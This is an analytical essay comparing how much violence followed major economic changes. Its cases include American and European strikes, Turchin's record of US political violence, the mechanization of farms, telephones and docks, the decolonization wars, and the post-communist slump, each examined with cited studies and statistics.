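Britain had a strike wave as large as any in America. In 1912 its workers lost about 41 million working days to disputes, most of them in a national coal strike by about a million miners. That strike involved very little violence and ended after Parliament passed a minimum wage law. In the Colorado coal strike of 1913–14, which included the Ludlow massacre, about ten thousand miners stopped work and 74 people died. Neither mining itself nor the size of the strike can explain the difference. British coal owners had dealt with unions for decades and did not keep private armies, while the Colorado companies refused to recognize the union and hired gunmen.

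In August 1911, during strikes by transport and railway workers, British soldiers shot dead two men in Liverpool and two more in Llanelli, in Wales, but such shootings did not become a pattern. In April 1912, Russian soldiers killed at least 150 strikers at the Lena goldfields in Siberia, more than died in any American strike. People seem to have died in American strikes at about twice the French rate, but nobody has counted deaths in other countries with the same care, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

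Sweden's deaths came on a single afternoon, 14 May 1931, when soldiers in the sawmill district of Ådalen fired on a march against strikebreakers and killed five people. Relative to population, that equals about 100 deaths in the United States of 1931, as many as in the great railroad strike of 1877. Sweden had one of the highest strike rates in the world in the 1920s, and its economy had been among the fastest-growing in Europe for decades, yet its soldiers never again fired on strikers. The Social Democrats came to power in 1932, and employers and unions signed a national agreement on bargaining in 1938.

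### American violence and the pace of change

Peter Turchin, who studies cycles in history, compiled a record of political violence that goes back further and covers more than strikes. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012) covers 1,590 riots, lynchings, assassinations, terrorist attacks and shooting rampages, each with at least one death. It leaves out the Civil War, because its deaths would have far outnumbered the rest. The first quarter of the nineteenth century was calm, and so were the 1940s and 1950s. Violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Deaths per capita rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 1860 and fell about fiftyfold in the three decades after 1920.

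Race or ethnicity was the most common issue in these events, ahead of labor and politics. Labor violence was highest around 1920. The peak around 1870 came largely from the struggle over Black citizenship in the South after the Civil War, and the one around 1970 from urban riots, civil rights and the Vietnam War.

The peaks in violence don't match the pace of economic change well. The first came when about half of all American workers still farmed. The fast industrial growth in the decades before 1920 does fit. But the number of Americans working on farms fell by more than a third between 1940 and 1960, one of the largest changes of occupation in the country's history, and much of that happened during the calmest decades of the twentieth century. Some displaced farm families moved to the cities that had riots in the 1960s, so a delayed effect is possible, but the timing alone can't establish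 it.

Turchin compared violence with five measures, including the share of immigrants, wages relative to output per head, and the largest fortune relative to the typical wage, but not with the speed of economic change. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.68 in the direction his theory predicts. The support is weaker than these figures suggest, because the data cover only one full long cycle, and series that rise and fall slowly often move together by chance. His projection of another peak in violence around 2020 has the same limitation.

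Turchin's data also have gaps. By comparing two separate lists of riots, he estimated that his database includes about half of those that newspapers or historians recorded. It includes a much smaller share of lynching victims, with 451 between 1882 and 1964 compared with at least 4,745 in official statistics. He therefore advises against comparing distant eras, though he trusts the timing of the peaks because both lists of riots show them.

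### Tractors, telephones and containers

American farm employment, counting family members, fell from about 13.6 million in 1910 to 4.5 million in 1970. Tractors, other machines, fertilizer and better pay in the cities all contributed. Farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.7 million in 1960. Eleven million people still worked on farms in 1940, and most of the decline came later, when war industries and then the long postwar boom provided other jobs. Many who left were young people who did not take over a family farm.

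The change was violent in some places. In the 1930s, when cities had few jobs, cotton planters in Arkansas and Missouri evicted many of their sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Federal payments for leaving land idle gave planters a reason to evict and the money for tractors. When sharecroppers formed a union in 1934, planters and their allies beat and shot at its members. There is no good count of the deaths. The attacks again came mainly from the side with more power, in response to organizing.

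Telephone operators lost their work more abruptly. Feigenbaum and Gross studied how dial telephones replaced operators, who connected calls by hand, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). In 1920, operators were about 2 percent of American working women and 4 percent of young, white, American-born ones. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing dial equipment around 1919. When a city changed over, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent at once, and the city lost about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women.

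The national total understates how large this was. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of only 16 percent, because the network kept growing and long-distance calls still needed operators. But Feigenbaum and Gross's age data imply that the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000. The number of other operators, mostly older women, rose.

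Young women who entered the labor market after a changeover to dial telephones were as likely to have a job as before. They became typists and secretaries, or waitresses at lower pay, and wages for young women as a group did not clearly fall. The women already working as operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and operators of all ages who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year, 33 had found other work, and the other 27 apparently had no job. There seems to have been no violence over dial telephones, although Feigenbaum and Gross were studying jobs, not protest.

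Shipping containers did similar damage to dock work. Longshoremen had loaded cargo piece by piece, but a crane could lift a container holding many tons. The first American container ship sailed in 1956. According to Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006), longshoremen got 1.4 million days of work on Manhattan's piers in 1963–64 and about 127,000 in 1975–76. Part of the work moved across the harbor to New Jersey, where far fewer men could handle the same cargo. Britain had about 60,000 registered dockers in the mid-1960s and 9,400 in 1989.

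American and British dockers fought these losses with long strikes, but they mainly won money and security. On the American West Coast, employers agreed in 1960 to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered men. In return, the union gave up rules that had kept gangs large. New York's longshoremen won a guaranteed annual income a few years later. In Britain in 1972, dockers picketed the inland depots where lower-paid workers packed containers, and a court jailed five of the pickets. A national strike followed. There was some fighting between pickets and police, but nobody died, and the settlement raised severance pay.

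### Why these changes stayed quiet

Among West Coast dockworkers and American coal miners, the fight for union recognition was deadlier than the later loss of work. Comparing the same occupation at different times helps show what keeps mechanization peaceful, which three cases already known to be quiet cannot do. On the docks, police shot two men dead in San Francisco in 1934, during a strike over union recognition and control of hiring. In 1960 the union that came out of that strike bargained away much of its members' work without bloodshed. Coal miners are an even stronger case. They accounted for a third of American strike deaths before 1947, when they were fighting for their union. Between 1950 and 1960 machines and the switch to oil and gas cut the number of soft-coal miners from about 415,000 to 170,000. Their union accepted the machines in exchange for higher pay and a welfare fund.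 There were shootings and dynamite attacks in eastern Kentucky in 1959, but far less violence than in the earlier mine wars.

Attrition, the shrinking of a workforce as people leave and nobody replaces them, explains some of the calm. If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation that stops hiring can shrink at that rate without dismissing anyone. American farm employment fell by 0.7 percent a year from 1910 to 1940, well below that rate, and by about 3 percent a year from 1940 to 1970, slightly above it. Telephone operators left much faster, at up to 40 percent a year. A changeover took two or three years to prepare, and three years without hiring would have cut the staff by about 78 percent (1 − 0.6³), close to the 80 percent cut that AT&T expected in large cities. The companies needed a full staff until the last day, so they could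 not stop hiring, but they could tell newcomers that the work was temporary. Attrition cannot explain what happened on the docks or in the mines, because British dock jobs fell by more than 7 percent a year and American coal jobs by more than 8 percent.

Most telephone operators were young, and companies preferred women who lived with relatives, so many had a home and another family income to fall back on. The dockers were older men with few other skills, who should have had the most reason to fight, but their unions won them pay for leaving. The older operators suffered the most in silence. They had no strong union, because company-run unions had replaced the operators' own by the early 1920s.

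Jobs elsewhere mattered too, but they don't fully explain the calm. Feigenbaum and Gross found that new work made up for less of the job loss where the Depression had weakened demand, yet the operators there did not riot either. Staggered timing may have helped. The mill town of Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in 1924, Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939, and the last exchange in AT&T's network in 1978, so operators never all lost their work at once. AT&T staggered the change for business reasons, not to keep the peace. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the way the rest of the business had grown up around its operators, and to automatic switching being profitable only in large markets.

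| Episode | Workers affected | Years | Violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silesian weavers | About 3,000 rioters among the region's handloom weavers | June 1844 | Attacks on merchants' property, shooting by troops | 11 |
| American strikes | Many industries, chiefly coal and railroads | 1877–1947 | Shootings, bombings, attacks on strikebreakers | At least 1,129 |
| British strike wave | About 1.5 million strikers in 1912, some 8 percent of workers | 1911–14 | Riots, shooting by troops | 4 shot in August 1911, and a few others |
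| Ådalen, Sweden | Sawmill and dock workers in one district | May 1931 | Shooting by troops | 5 |
| American farm mechanization | Farm workers, about 31 percent of all workers in 1910 | 1910–70 | Evictions, attacks on sharecroppers' unions in the 1930s | No reliable count |
| Dial telephones | About 2 percent of young, white, American-born women's jobs in each city | 1919–78 | None known | None known |
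| Containers in British ports | About 60,000 dockers, well under 1 percent of workers | Mid-1960s to 1989 | Strikes, clashes on picket lines | None known |

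## Were the wars of decolonization caused by economic change?

The main dispute in the colonies that became independent after 1945 was over who should govern, which was not in question when American miners and British dockers lost their work. Some colonies had also gone through harsh economic change, in which settlers took the best land and farmers became laborers. Several of these had long wars, and in a few, above all Kenya, economic change helped cause the fighting. Across all the newly independent colonies, though, violence was much more closely associated with the change of government than with economic change.

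### How many colonies fought for independence?

*The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence* (Head, Mayer and Ries, 2010) lists the separations of colonies from their rulers since 1900 and labels each one amicable or hostile. About 100 of them came after 1945, excluding the break-ups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia and the splits of Bangladesh from Pakistan and Eritrea from Ethiopia. Only seven of these are labeled hostile: Syria, Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos, Algeria, Angola and Namibia.

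Seven percent is too low for a base rate of violence. The study is about trade, and it classes Kenya, Malaya, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau and Zimbabwe as amicable, though all five had serious wars. Armed revolts also killed hundreds or thousands of people in Cyprus, Cameroon, Madagascar, Morocco, Tunisia, Cambodia, South Yemen and Palestine. Adding these thirteen cases raises the count from 7 to 20, or about a fifth of the total.

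Fearon and Laitin count 13 anticolonial wars, considering only countries that had at least half a million people in 1990. About 65 former colonies were that large, so the rate is again about a fifth. The smaller ones, such as Tuvalu and Dominica, had no wars of independence. With the longer list of 20 revolts, the rate among the larger colonies is about 30 percent.

Neither figure is far above the ordinary rate of civil war, about 18 percent over ten years, and most colonies waited more than ten years after 1945 for independence. But counting only wars against the ruler leaves out some of the worst killing. Britain left India in 1947 without a war, and the separation is listed as amicable. Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs killed several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, as Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan.

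### The first two years of a new state

Wars after independence need a separate count because the new government, rather than the empire, was fighting them. Fearon and Laitin compared states in their first two years with older ones, holding income, population, terrain and other conditions constant. The odds that a civil war would start were 5.25 times higher in the first two years. They report that a new state had about an 11 percent chance of civil war in those two years, roughly the same as the typical country's 10 percent chance over a decade.

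They explain this by the military weakness of the new government, which has lost the backing of the imperial army and has only untested forces of its own. The Congo fits this account well. Belgium left on 30 June 1960, the army mutinied within a week, and the copper province of Katanga declared its own independence on 11 July. Copper helps to explain why Katanga's leaders wanted to secede and why Belgian interests helped them. But the mines had been working since before the First World War, so they don't explain why Katanga seceded that July.

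French policy in Africa offers a rough test of the idea. Until the late 1980s, France gave military support to the rulers of most of its former colonies south of the Sahara. Three civil wars began in those 16 countries before 1990, or 0.65 per 100 country-years. In the region's other 25 countries, 17 began, or 2.4 per 100. Many countries in both groups were poor and depended on exporting a few crops or minerals. After adjusting for income and other conditions, the odds of a civil war starting were still only a little over a third as high in the French group, though a gap that size could be chance (p = 0.11). Most of the French group also kept a currency tied to the franc, so military support was not the only difference between the groups.

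### From empire to nation-state

Counting wars only from independence may miss half of the pattern. Wimmer and Min (2006), in *From Empire to Nation-State*, took the borders of 2001 and traced the wars inside each territory back to 1816, whoever ruled it, so a revolt in British Kenya counts for Kenya and not for Britain. Their data cover 150 territories and 484 wars, each with more than 1,000 battle deaths. For each territory, they set year zero as the year it became a nation-state, meaning that it controlled its own foreign policy and had a constitution that made a nation of equal citizens sovereign. They then calculated how often wars began before and after that year.

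More than twice as many territories were at war around year zero as several decades earlier or later. Wars of secession peaked just before it, and other civil wars rose just after it, from 0.4 percent of territories a year to nearly 2 percent. Wimmer and Min explain this by a change in what makes a government legitimate. An empire can rule many peoples in the name of God or civilization, but a nation-state rules in the name of one people. Its politicians therefore gain by favoring the majority, and minorities have a reason to resist or leave.

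Part of the peak results from the method. A successful war of secession creates a nation-state, so such wars will cluster just before the year of its creation, whatever caused them. Wimmer, in *Waves of War*, later described the shift to the nation-state as both cause and consequence of the wars. The United States also counts as a nation-state in these data only from the abolition of slavery, which puts the Civil War just before the transition. Neither problem explains why other civil wars became more frequent afterward.

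The two teams disagree about whether discrimination against minorities makes civil war more likely. In Wimmer and Min's data for the years after 1950, each 10-point increase on a 100-point scale of political discrimination raised the odds of civil war by about 16 percent. Fearon and Laitin found no such effect, but they measured policy on language and religion rather than access to power. Wimmer and Min's measure also has a weakness. It comes from a list of minorities that had already mobilized or suffered discrimination, so a group could be on the list because it had rebelled.

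Low income is also linked to civil war in Wimmer and Min's data, where $1,000 less income per head raises the odds by about a third. But a country's income level doesn't show how fast its economy was changing, and neither team measured that or how many workers had lost their land. Evidence on both has to come from individual colonies.

### Settlers, land and labor

Algeria's war of independence, from 1954 to 1962, killed several hundred thousand people. The country had about a million European settlers. In 1954 some 22,000 European farms averaged more than 120 hectares each, while about 630,000 Muslim farms averaged less than 12. This inequality was a strong grievance but an old one, since settlers had acquired nearly all of their land by 1920. The Muslim population had roughly doubled since 1900, which increased pressure on the remaining land. The more sudden changes were political. Colonial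 officials had rigged elections to the Algerian assembly since 1948, and in May 1954 France lost the decisive battle of its war in Vietnam.

The case for an economic cause is stronger in Kenya. The colonial government reserved some of the best farmland, the "White Highlands", for a few thousand European farmers. Kikuyu families lived there as squatters, working part of the year in return for a plot and grazing. After 1945, high crop prices and tractors made the land worth more to the settlers than the squatters' labor. The settlers cut back plots and herds, and between 1946 and 1952 more than 100,000 Kikuyu, about a tenth of all Kikuyu, had to move to crowded reserves. Former squatters were prominent in the Mau Mau rising that began in 1952. At least 12,000 people died, and perhaps as many as 50,000, nearly all of them African.

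When and where the uprising happened, and who joined it, fit the opportunity-cost explanation, because families without land had little to lose by fighting. A grievance explanation fits just as well, because the squatters believed the land was theirs. The uprising was also partly a civil war among the Kikuyu, in which the landless fought chiefs and landowners who sided with the government.

Britain responded with mass detention, but also with land reform. From 1954 it gave Kikuyu farmers individual titles and let more of them grow coffee, which mostly helped those who had stayed loyal. From 1962 it helped pay for the purchase of about a million acres from settlers, and some 35,000 African families received farms on that land. Kenya became independent in 1963, and a University of Rochester article on ethnic violence in Africa lists it among the countries that avoided civil wars like those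 in Sudan and Uganda. But the transfers created a new dispute, because many of the farms were in the Rift Valley, where other groups had older claims. Kikuyu who had settled there were among the main targets of the violence after the 2007 election, which killed more than 1,100 people.

Land reform could also provoke a revolt. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a 1951 law limited African farmers' herds and divided communal land into individual plots, which left many young men without land. Resistance to the law helped nationalists organize in the countryside. In South Vietnam in the 1950s, the government let landlords collect rent again on land that the communists had given to tenants, and the communists recruited among those tenants. Unlike the Kenyan purchases, which gave land to people who needed it, these reforms took land from people who were using it.

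Chlouba (2022), in *Liberation Wars as Critical Junctures*, argues that former colonies have much lower inequality today if they won independence in a war that settlers did not lead, because victory destroyed the settlers' property rights. This supports the view that land was one of the things at stake, though it can't show that land started the wars.

### Colonies that stayed quiet

Swaziland lost a larger share of its land than Algeria did. In 1907 Britain left the Swazi about a third of the country and gave the rest to the Crown and to European holders of concessions. The Swazi bought back part of it over the following decades, and the country became independent peacefully in 1968. Its settlers were few and did not control the government, and the Swazi king could take over from Britain.

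The Gold Coast, now Ghana, had gone from subsistence farming to being the world's largest cocoa exporter within a generation. In the late 1940s the government cut down diseased cocoa trees against the farmers' wishes, and imported goods became expensive. Riots in Accra and other towns in 1948 killed 29 people. Britain then wrote a new constitution, held elections in 1951 and left in 1957.

Geography also affected whether a movement took up arms. *Critical Junctures* (Wantchékon and García-Ponce, 2013) divides African independence movements into rural insurgencies and urban protests, and uses rough terrain to predict the insurgencies. Kenya's rebels could hide in the forests of Mount Kenya and the Aberdare range. An equally angry population on open ground might have had to strike or march instead.

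| Episode | Workers affected | Years | Violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Much of the Muslim farm population, over about a century | War 1954–62 | War of independence, terrorism, reprisals | Several hundred thousand |
| Kenya | More than 100,000 evicted Kikuyu, workers and families, about 2 percent of the population | Evictions 1946–52, war 1952–60 | Insurgency, mass detention, executions | 12,000 to 50,000 |
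| Gold Coast | Cocoa farmers and townspeople; share uncertain | 1948 | Riots, shooting by police | 29 |
| Swaziland | Most farming families, after the loss of two-thirds of the land | 1907–68 | Little | No reliable count |
| Partition of India | No large economic change at the time | 1946–48 | Massacres between religious groups | Several hundred thousand to 1 million |

### Did the loss of colonial trade matter?

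Colonies sold most of their exports to the ruling country, so independence could have caused violence by ruining that trade. Head and colleagues used data for 1948 to 2006 to estimate how much two countries should trade given their size, income and other ties, then followed trade between each colony and its former ruler for up to 60 years after independence. On average, trade had fallen by about 65 percent after forty years, but most of their estimates show little change in the first ten. The risk of civil war was highest in the first two years, so the fall in trade came too late to explain that early risk.

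Trade collapsed immediately after hostile separations, which suggests that conflict cut trade rather than the reverse. Ghana and Ivory Coast, neighbors of similar size, also don't fit the idea that losing trade led to war. When Ivory Coast became independent in 1960, its exports favored France over Britain 79 times as strongly as the sizes of the two economies would predict, and in 2006 they still did so 6 times as strongly. Ghana's bias toward Britain fell from about 13 times to 1.9. Ivory Coast kept more of its old trade, yet it had a civil war from 2002 and Ghana has had none.

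A country's trade totals can miss a sudden shock to its economy. Most of the roughly 300,000 Portuguese in Angola left in 1975, taking much of the country's technical skill with them, and the economy collapsed as a civil war began. But they were fleeing the war and the change of government, so the economic shock was mainly a result of the political upheaval.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

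Independence turned a colonial boundary into an international border, gave the army new commanders, and gave a different group the right to rule. It also brought the settlers' land and the colony's trade into question. Because these changes happened together, comparing the years before and after independence can't show which of them caused a war. Economic change may also have produced the demand for independence, since colonial schools, ports and mines created the clerks and workers who joined nationalist parties. Fearon and Laitin think this demand mattered less than the balance of power. The five empires in their data had seen fairly little rebellion before the Second World War, and oppression did not suddenly get worse after it. But the war had weakened the empires, and the new United Nations supported their opponents.

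Colonies where the causes did not occur together are more informative. Portugal fought for over ten years to keep Guinea-Bissau, which had few settlers, and gave up only after the 1974 revolution in Lisbon. France almost had to force independence on Gabon in 1960, despite its interest in the country's oil and uranium. Zambia had tens of thousands of Europeans and a rich copper industry, but Britain agreed to majority rule and no war of independence followed. A ruler's refusal to leave seems to predict war better than a settler economy does. This evidence is partly circular, though, because rulers show how firmly they will refuse only when someone fights them.

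The main effect of settler economies was probably to make colonial rulers refuse independence. France gave up Morocco and Tunisia in 1956 but fought on in Algeria, which it governed as part of France and whose settlers had deputies in the French parliament. *Civilized Barbarism*, which uses a new data set of 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, raises the possibility that competition with settlers over land and labor also makes such wars more brutal.

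A forecaster should not use the one-in-five rate for colonies or the 5.25 multiplier for new states to predict violence in a country where the borders, control of the army and the government's right to rule are not in dispute. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a country with an income of $9,505 per head in 1985 dollars, richer than nine-tenths of their cases, has a 1 percent chance of a civil war in a decade. If economic change raised that risk as much as independence does, and for all ten years, the chance would be about 5 percent. This is a rough ceiling, since the multiplier was estimated mostly from poor countries, and it covers only civil war, not riots or strikes. The colonial cases become relevant if an economic crisis splits the army, leads a region to secede or leaves two governments claiming power. Kenya is also relevant where people who lose their livelihoods cannot vote and the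 government sides with those who gain from the loss.

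## Why did the collapse of communist economies bring so little revolt?

The end of communism brought an economic crisis and new borders at the same time. Communist governments lost power from East Berlin to Moscow between 1989 and 1991, and by 1993 the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up into 22 states. Output fell almost everywhere. Some of the new states went to war, as some former colonies had, but most of the region's roughly 400 million people responded to the slump with strikes, emigration and protest votes. China, whose Communist Party stayed in power, dismissed tens of millions of state workers a few years later, also without a general revolt.

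### How deep was the slump?

Official figures in a 2001 paper by the economist Anders Åslund for the Carnegie Endowment show falls in output ranging from 13 percent in the Czech Republic (1989 to 1992) to 77 percent in Georgia (1989 to 1994). In *An End to "Patience"?*, a study of protest in eighteen post-communist countries, Beissinger and Sasse put the fall in the three years after 1991 at 23 percent in Estonia, 37 percent in Russia, 55 percent in Ukraine and 59 percent in Moldova. By comparison, American output fell by a little over a quarter in the Great Depression.

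Åslund thinks the official figures exaggerate the collapse. Managers under communism had reason to overstate what they produced, some of their goods were worth little to anyone, and the statistics missed much of the new private trade. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2000), he concludes that welfare fell far less than output. If he is right, people had less reason to revolt than the statistics suggest.

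Their losses were still large. According to figures cited in *Divide and pacify*, Pieter Vanhuysse's study of Hungary and Poland, the real income of Polish workers' families fell by 34 percent in 1990 and was still 23 percent below its 1989 level in 1994. Between 1989 and 1996 the number of people paying into the pension system fell by 14 percent in Poland and 25 percent in Hungary. Some of those who stopped paying in had moved to unregistered jobs, so these declines overstate the loss of work.

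Job losses in the former Soviet Union were smaller than the fall in output would suggest. In *Institutional Determinants of Labor Reallocation in Transition*, Boeri and Terrell (2002) explain that social policy in Central Europe held up the lowest wages, which forced old firms to restructure or close, while governments farther east let wages fall. Russian employment fell by about 15 percent between 1990 and 1998 while output fell by about 40 percent, and many Russians kept jobs that paid them months late.

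### Which states went to war?

By the mid-1990s, nine communist states had become 27. Eight of the 27 had a war on their territory in the 1990s that killed about 1,000 people or more: Croatia, Bosnia, Serbia (in Kosovo), Russia (in Chechnya), Georgia, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Moldova. Moldova is borderline, since some counts of its dead are well under 1,000. The eight exclude Armenia, which fought in Azerbaijan's war over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Slovenia, whose ten-day war killed fewer than a hundred people. Eight in 27 is 30 percent, compared with the ordinary rate of about 18 percent over a decade.

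All eight wars were in the 22 states that emerged when the three federations broke up. The other five states, Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, kept their old borders and had no civil war. But five is a small sample, and if these states had faced the same risk as the 22, all five would still have avoided civil war about one time in ten.

The depth of a country's slump poorly predicts whether it had a war. Georgia and Moldova had very deep slumps and wars, but Ukraine's output fell almost as much as Moldova's and it stayed at peace in the 1990s. Latvia had no war either, though its output fell by 32 percent in 1992 alone. Russia's slump hit the whole country, but its war was in Chechnya, a small republic that had declared independence. War also deepened some of the slumps, so the correlation between the two overstates how much slumps led to war. Georgia's output collapsed while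 it was fighting, and Azerbaijan's blockade cut off Armenia's fuel. The fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh began in 1988, before the Soviet economy had shrunk.

In seven of the eight states, the two sides fought over whether a region would belong to the state. In the eighth, Tajikistan, regional factions fought for control of the government. These wars fit the high risk that Fearon and Laitin found in the first two years of a new state. Most disputes over sovereignty still ended without war. The Czechs and Slovaks agreed to separate, Tatarstan signed a treaty with Moscow in 1994, and Crimea accepted autonomy within Ukraine. A dispute over sovereignty made war possible, but whether it broke out depended on other conditions, such as who had weapons and outside help.

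Yugoslavia is the best case for an economic cause of violence. Its government spent the 1980s repaying foreign debt through austerity, and prices rose more than tenfold in 1989. Slovenia and Croatia, the richest republics, resented paying for the poorer ones, and the federal government had little left to offer anyone. Poland also had heavy debts and very high inflation in 1989, but it had no republics that could secede, and it stayed peaceful. The economic crisis probably helped to break up the Yugoslav federation, and the break-up led to the wars.

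Albania is the clearest case of an economic collapse that led directly to mass violence. By 1996 about two-thirds of Albanians had put money into pyramid schemes, which paid old investors with the deposits of new ones and owed almost half of the country's annual output. When the schemes failed in early 1997, crowds looted the army's weapons depots, the government lost control of the south, and about 2,000 people died. The state's sovereignty was not in dispute, but the police and army had largely dissolved, and many Albanians blamed the government for backing the schemes.

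### Protest and patience

Most forecasters in 1990 expected worse than what happened. The political scientist Béla Greskovits asked in a 1998 book why Eastern Europeans had protested less than Latin Americans did under economic reforms a decade earlier. When people in Caracas rioted over higher bus fares in 1989 and the army responded, nearly 300 people died by the official count. Researchers who collected newspaper reports found 1,476 protests in Poland and 699 in Hungary between 1989 and 1993. About 8 percent of the Polish protests and 3 percent of the Hungarian ones were violent. The researchers found reports of one death in Poland and none in Hungary.

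Strike rates show a similar gap. Vanhuysse divided the working days lost by the number of people aged 15 to 64, because a count per worker would rise whenever a government moved workers into retirement. Between 1990 and 1995, Poland lost an average of 28 days a year per thousand people in that age group, Romania 11, Hungary 9 and the Czech Republic 1. Sweden lost 47 and Britain 20. In the 1980s, Venezuela lost 39, Brazil 144 and Peru 184. Countries define strikes differently, and the Hungarian figures omit short stoppages, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Hungary and Peru. During a slump, a low strike rate is weaker evidence that workers are patient, because they gain little by striking at a firm that can't sell its goods.

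Greskovits argued that Eastern Europeans coped in ways other than protest, by working off the books, evading taxes, and expressing their anger at governments in elections. He also pointed to ways the region differed from Latin America: less poverty and inequality, better education, an older and more rural population, higher social spending, and no recent tradition of political violence.

Vanhuysse accepts that these conditions set Eastern Europe apart from Latin America, but they don't explain the differences between Eastern European countries. The Czech Republic had the fewest strikes of his three main countries, even though it had the lowest social spending (24 percent of output, compared with 27 in Poland and 29 in Hungary), the smallest rural population and the largest rise in inequality. Poland and Hungary had almost the same rural share of the population, but Poland lost three times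 as many days to strikes as Hungary.

### Pensions for people who were not old

Vanhuysse argues that governments split up the people most likely to protest. Workers who expect to lose their jobs are dangerous to a government because they still meet every day, have a union, and share a grievance. Once some are on unemployment benefit and others on a pension, they lose touch with their workmates and compete for the same public money. They can also earn cash in the informal economy, so they lose a day's pay if they spend the day protesting. This last point applies the opportunity-cost explanation of violence to marches and strikes.

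Large numbers of Poles and Hungarians retired early. Vanhuysse estimated how many by adding the growth in old-age and disability pensioners and subtracting the growth in the population over 60. By this estimate, 934,000 more Poles and 506,000 more Hungarians had retired by 1996 than population ageing can explain, about 4 percent of working-age Poles and 7 percent of working-age Hungarians. Disability pensions in Hungary grew by 49 percent in seven years, more than anyone attributes to worsening health. Polish women with thirty years of work could retire at 50. Pensioners' household incomes in Poland had returned to their 1989 level by 1994, but workers' incomes had not.

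These pensions were expensive. Hungary had 51 pensioners for every 100 contributors in 1989 and 84 in 1996, and Poland's ratio rose from 39 to 61. Other writers describe the boom as an accidental result of hurried decisions. Vanhuysse replies that governments saw the bills every year and kept passing laws that made early retirement easier. This shows that they accepted the cost, but it is weaker evidence of why. They could have done it just to win pensioners' votes.

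The Czech Republic is a problem for the theory, because it was the quietest of the three countries and had no pension boom. Its unemployment averaged only 3 percent between 1990 and 1995, compared with 12 percent in Poland, so it had fewer losers to divide. The timing in Poland doesn't fit well either. About half of the extra retirements came in 1991, yet the days lost to strikes rose from 21 per thousand people that year to 94 in 1992. The strikes might have been worse without the pensions, but we can't know. Evidence from only two countries supports early pensions as one way to lower the risk of protest in countries with mass unemployment.

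### Votes, independence and hope

Elections gave people another way to punish governments. In 17 elections across seven post-communist countries, governing parties won a smaller share of the vote where unemployment was higher. Voters returned the former communists to power in Poland in 1993 and in Hungary in 1994. Hungarian police recorded no unlawful protest that year. Voters could remove the people responsible for the market reforms, but the new governments largely kept the reforms.

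The right to vote can't explain the contrast with Latin America, because Peru and Brazil were also new democracies when their strike rates were so high. Vanhuysse cites a study of 40 years of data in which democracies had nearly three times as many strikes as dictatorships and almost twice as many demonstrations and riots. Elections may keep protest from turning violent without making it less common.

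Leaders could also ask for patience in the name of the nation. Greskovits and Bohle later argued in *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience in East-Central Europe* that reformers relied on popular demands for social welfare in some countries and for a regained national identity in others. The second approach seems to fit the Baltic states, which had just left the Soviet Union and spent less on people hurt by the reforms. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who designed Poland's reforms, thought that every new democracy had a short period of "extraordinary politics" in which people would accept hardship.

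Latvia had two slumps, and the smaller one brought far more protest. In 1992, when output fell by 32 percent, Beissinger and Sasse found only three major demonstrations over the economy, with 3,600 people in all. In 2009, when output was 22 percent below its 2007 level, there were thirteen, with more than 50,000 people in all. One turned into a riot. The year's protests left 43 people injured and led to more than 250 arrests.

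Beissinger and Sasse attribute the change partly to expectations, because growth and European Union membership had led Latvians to expect rising living standards. This is a version of the grievance explanation. Estonia also joined the Union and had a severe slump, but it had only one recorded economic protest between 2007 and 2010. Beissinger and Sasse attribute that difference to Estonians' greater trust in their government and to parties that did less to organize discontent. The press probably covered the Latvia of 2009 better than the Latvia of 1992, but coverage alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two years.

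### Polish strikes and the marches on Bucharest

Some researchers reject the idea that Poles were patient. Grzegorz Ekiert and Jan Kubik, whose work supplied the counts of Polish protests, described the wave as exceptionally large. Vanhuysse answers that less than 1 percent of working-age Poles joined a strike in 1990 or 1991, and only 3 percent did in 1992. Poland had more unrest than its neighbors, but not an unusual amount compared with Denmark or Sweden. Its protests were also much smaller than the Solidarity strikes of 1980 and 1981 under communist rule.

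More than 1,000 people died in Romania's revolution of December 1989. Coal miners from the Jiu Valley later marched on the capital several times. In June 1990 President Ion Iliescu called on them to defend his government against demonstrators in central Bucharest. The miners beat students and wrecked the offices of opposition parties, and at least four people died during the unrest. The violence of that march was political, carried out in support of the government, and had little to do with the slump.

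Two later marches were about economic losses. In September 1991, miners angry about pay and prices fought the police in Bucharest, several people died, and the prime minister, Petre Roman, resigned. In January 1999, miners marched against pit closures and broke through police lines, but turned back after the government made concessions. The miners still had jobs, a union and a single valley to organize in, so they fit Vanhuysse's description of the workers a government should fear. There were few such groups, and the other unions did not join them in force.

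### The killings that did increase

Political violence stayed rare in most of the region, but ordinary murder became much more common in Russia. *The changing nature of murder in Russia*, by Chervyakov, Shkolnikov and colleagues, reports that the country's homicide death rate rose rapidly in the 1990s to about 20 times the rate in western Europe. The rate was about 14 per 100,000 people in 1990 and 32 in 1994. In a population of 148 million, that meant about 27,000 more killings in 1994 than at the 1990 rate, which is more than ten times the death toll of the Albanian revolt.

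The rise in murders began before the market reforms of 1992. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Remains a Dangerous Place* cites a Moscow forensic official who counted 200 to 300 murders a year in the city from the 1960s to the late 1980s, 688 in 1989, 1,795 in 1992 and 2,863 in 1994. He said almost all the earlier murders had happened in drunken brawls. Gangs fighting over newly private property accounted for part of the increase, but most victims were still poor men killed by an acquaintance, often when both were drunk.

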